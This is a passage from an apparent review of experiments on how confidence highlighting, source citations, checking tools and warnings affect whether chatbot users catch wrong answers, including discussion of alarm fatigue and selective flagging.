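In the second experiment, all 120 people used an AI tool, this time built on GPT-3. Some saw measurements in red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less. Others also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the hard pair, 26% of people chose correctly with no colors, 53% with red only and 58% with both.

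The colors improved discrimination because people checked more when they needed to. Among participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 (21%) with colors asked a useful follow-up question on an easy pair, and 15 of 31 (48%) did so on the hard one. Without colors, only 2 of 19 did so on either pair.

The experiment tested the colors under favorable conditions, however. The researchers had supplied the model with correct measurements for everything except the first query about the hard pair, so anyone who asked again got the right figures. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake. In real use, some wrong numbers would also appear in green, and some right ones in red. The colors helped a great deal, but people still had to notice them and act on them, and even under these conditions more than four in ten people who saw them chose the wrong vehicle.

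This result can be compatible with Li and Aral's conclusion that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Spatharioti and colleagues recorded whether people made the right choice. Good highlighting should lower trust in an answer that contains a doubtful number, and a shopper who sees a red number may rate the whole answer lower, ask again and buy the right car. Reliability ratings in the SUV experiment fit this explanation. They were slightly lower with colors (3.8 and 4.0 out of 5, against 4.1 without), although the differences could be chance.

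Highlighting did worse in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. On the logic questions, it led people to follow less of the bad advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the good advice. The type of question may explain the difference. A number such as cargo space may well be wrong if the model gives it a low probability. In a logical argument, however, an improbable word may just be an unusual way of making a sound point, so the color can draw attention to something that isn't an error.

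Telling users where a system tends to fail is another way to direct their attention. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people spot errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents asked for something closer to this than to a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

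### Making sources easier to check

Explanations and sources can both make an answer look better supported, but they affect readers differently. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation makes an answer feel complete, whereas a source makes it easier to check.

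Ordinary links do this only partly, since a reader may have to search a long page for one sentence. Claim-level citation, a more ambitious proposal, would link each claim to the exact passage that supports it. If this cut the two-minute check in the earlier example to 15 seconds and the check caught errors as often, checking an AI Overview would be worthwhile whenever an error would waste more than about three and a half minutes of the user's time, instead of 28.

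The check might catch errors less often, though. Reading the cited passage can reveal that the chatbot misstated it, but not that the page is wrong or that a propagandist planted it. The citations also have to be right, and Amani and colleagues found that they often aren't. Attaching a link to every claim could therefore produce more bad links, which would make things worse for readers who trust links without opening them. A company could have a second program compare each claim with its cited passage and remove claims that don't match, but such a program can also reject sound claims, as HallOumi did when Agnoli and colleagues used it.

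A tool can also check answers for the user. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a compulsory button showed whether evidence supported the answer. This leaves the user less work than any label does. But the user then trusts the checking tool instead of the chatbot, and the tool also makes errors.

### Whether the effects last

All these experiments were short. Orchinik and Rand tested their warning on one conversation, Spatharioti and colleagues used three choices, and Kim and colleagues' participants took about 20 minutes. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may see the same notice thousands of times a year.

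Bo and colleagues expect a standing disclaimer to lose its effect through "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. They think it may work best for new or occasional users. Todkar reports signs that people already overlook warnings at the top of AI text. The evidence is a rating of 3.11 for the banner and 3.12 for no disclaimer, but people answered the question even when they had no disclaimer to rate. A single survey also couldn't show people getting used to a warning over time.

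A selective warning might stay effective longer than a notice under every answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A notice under every answer is unnecessary 950 times, so users are usually right to ignore it. If the chatbot instead flagged 80% of its wrong answers and, by mistake, 5% of its right ones, it would flag 40 wrong answers and about 48 right ones. Nearly half the warnings would be justified, which would give users a reason to keep reading them. But 10 wrong answers would have no flag, and users who rely on the flags might check those answers less than they do now.

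Researchers could test this without a chatbot company's help. A browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's could add or remove warnings at random for several months. It would also need to record whether people checked wrong answers more often than correct ones.
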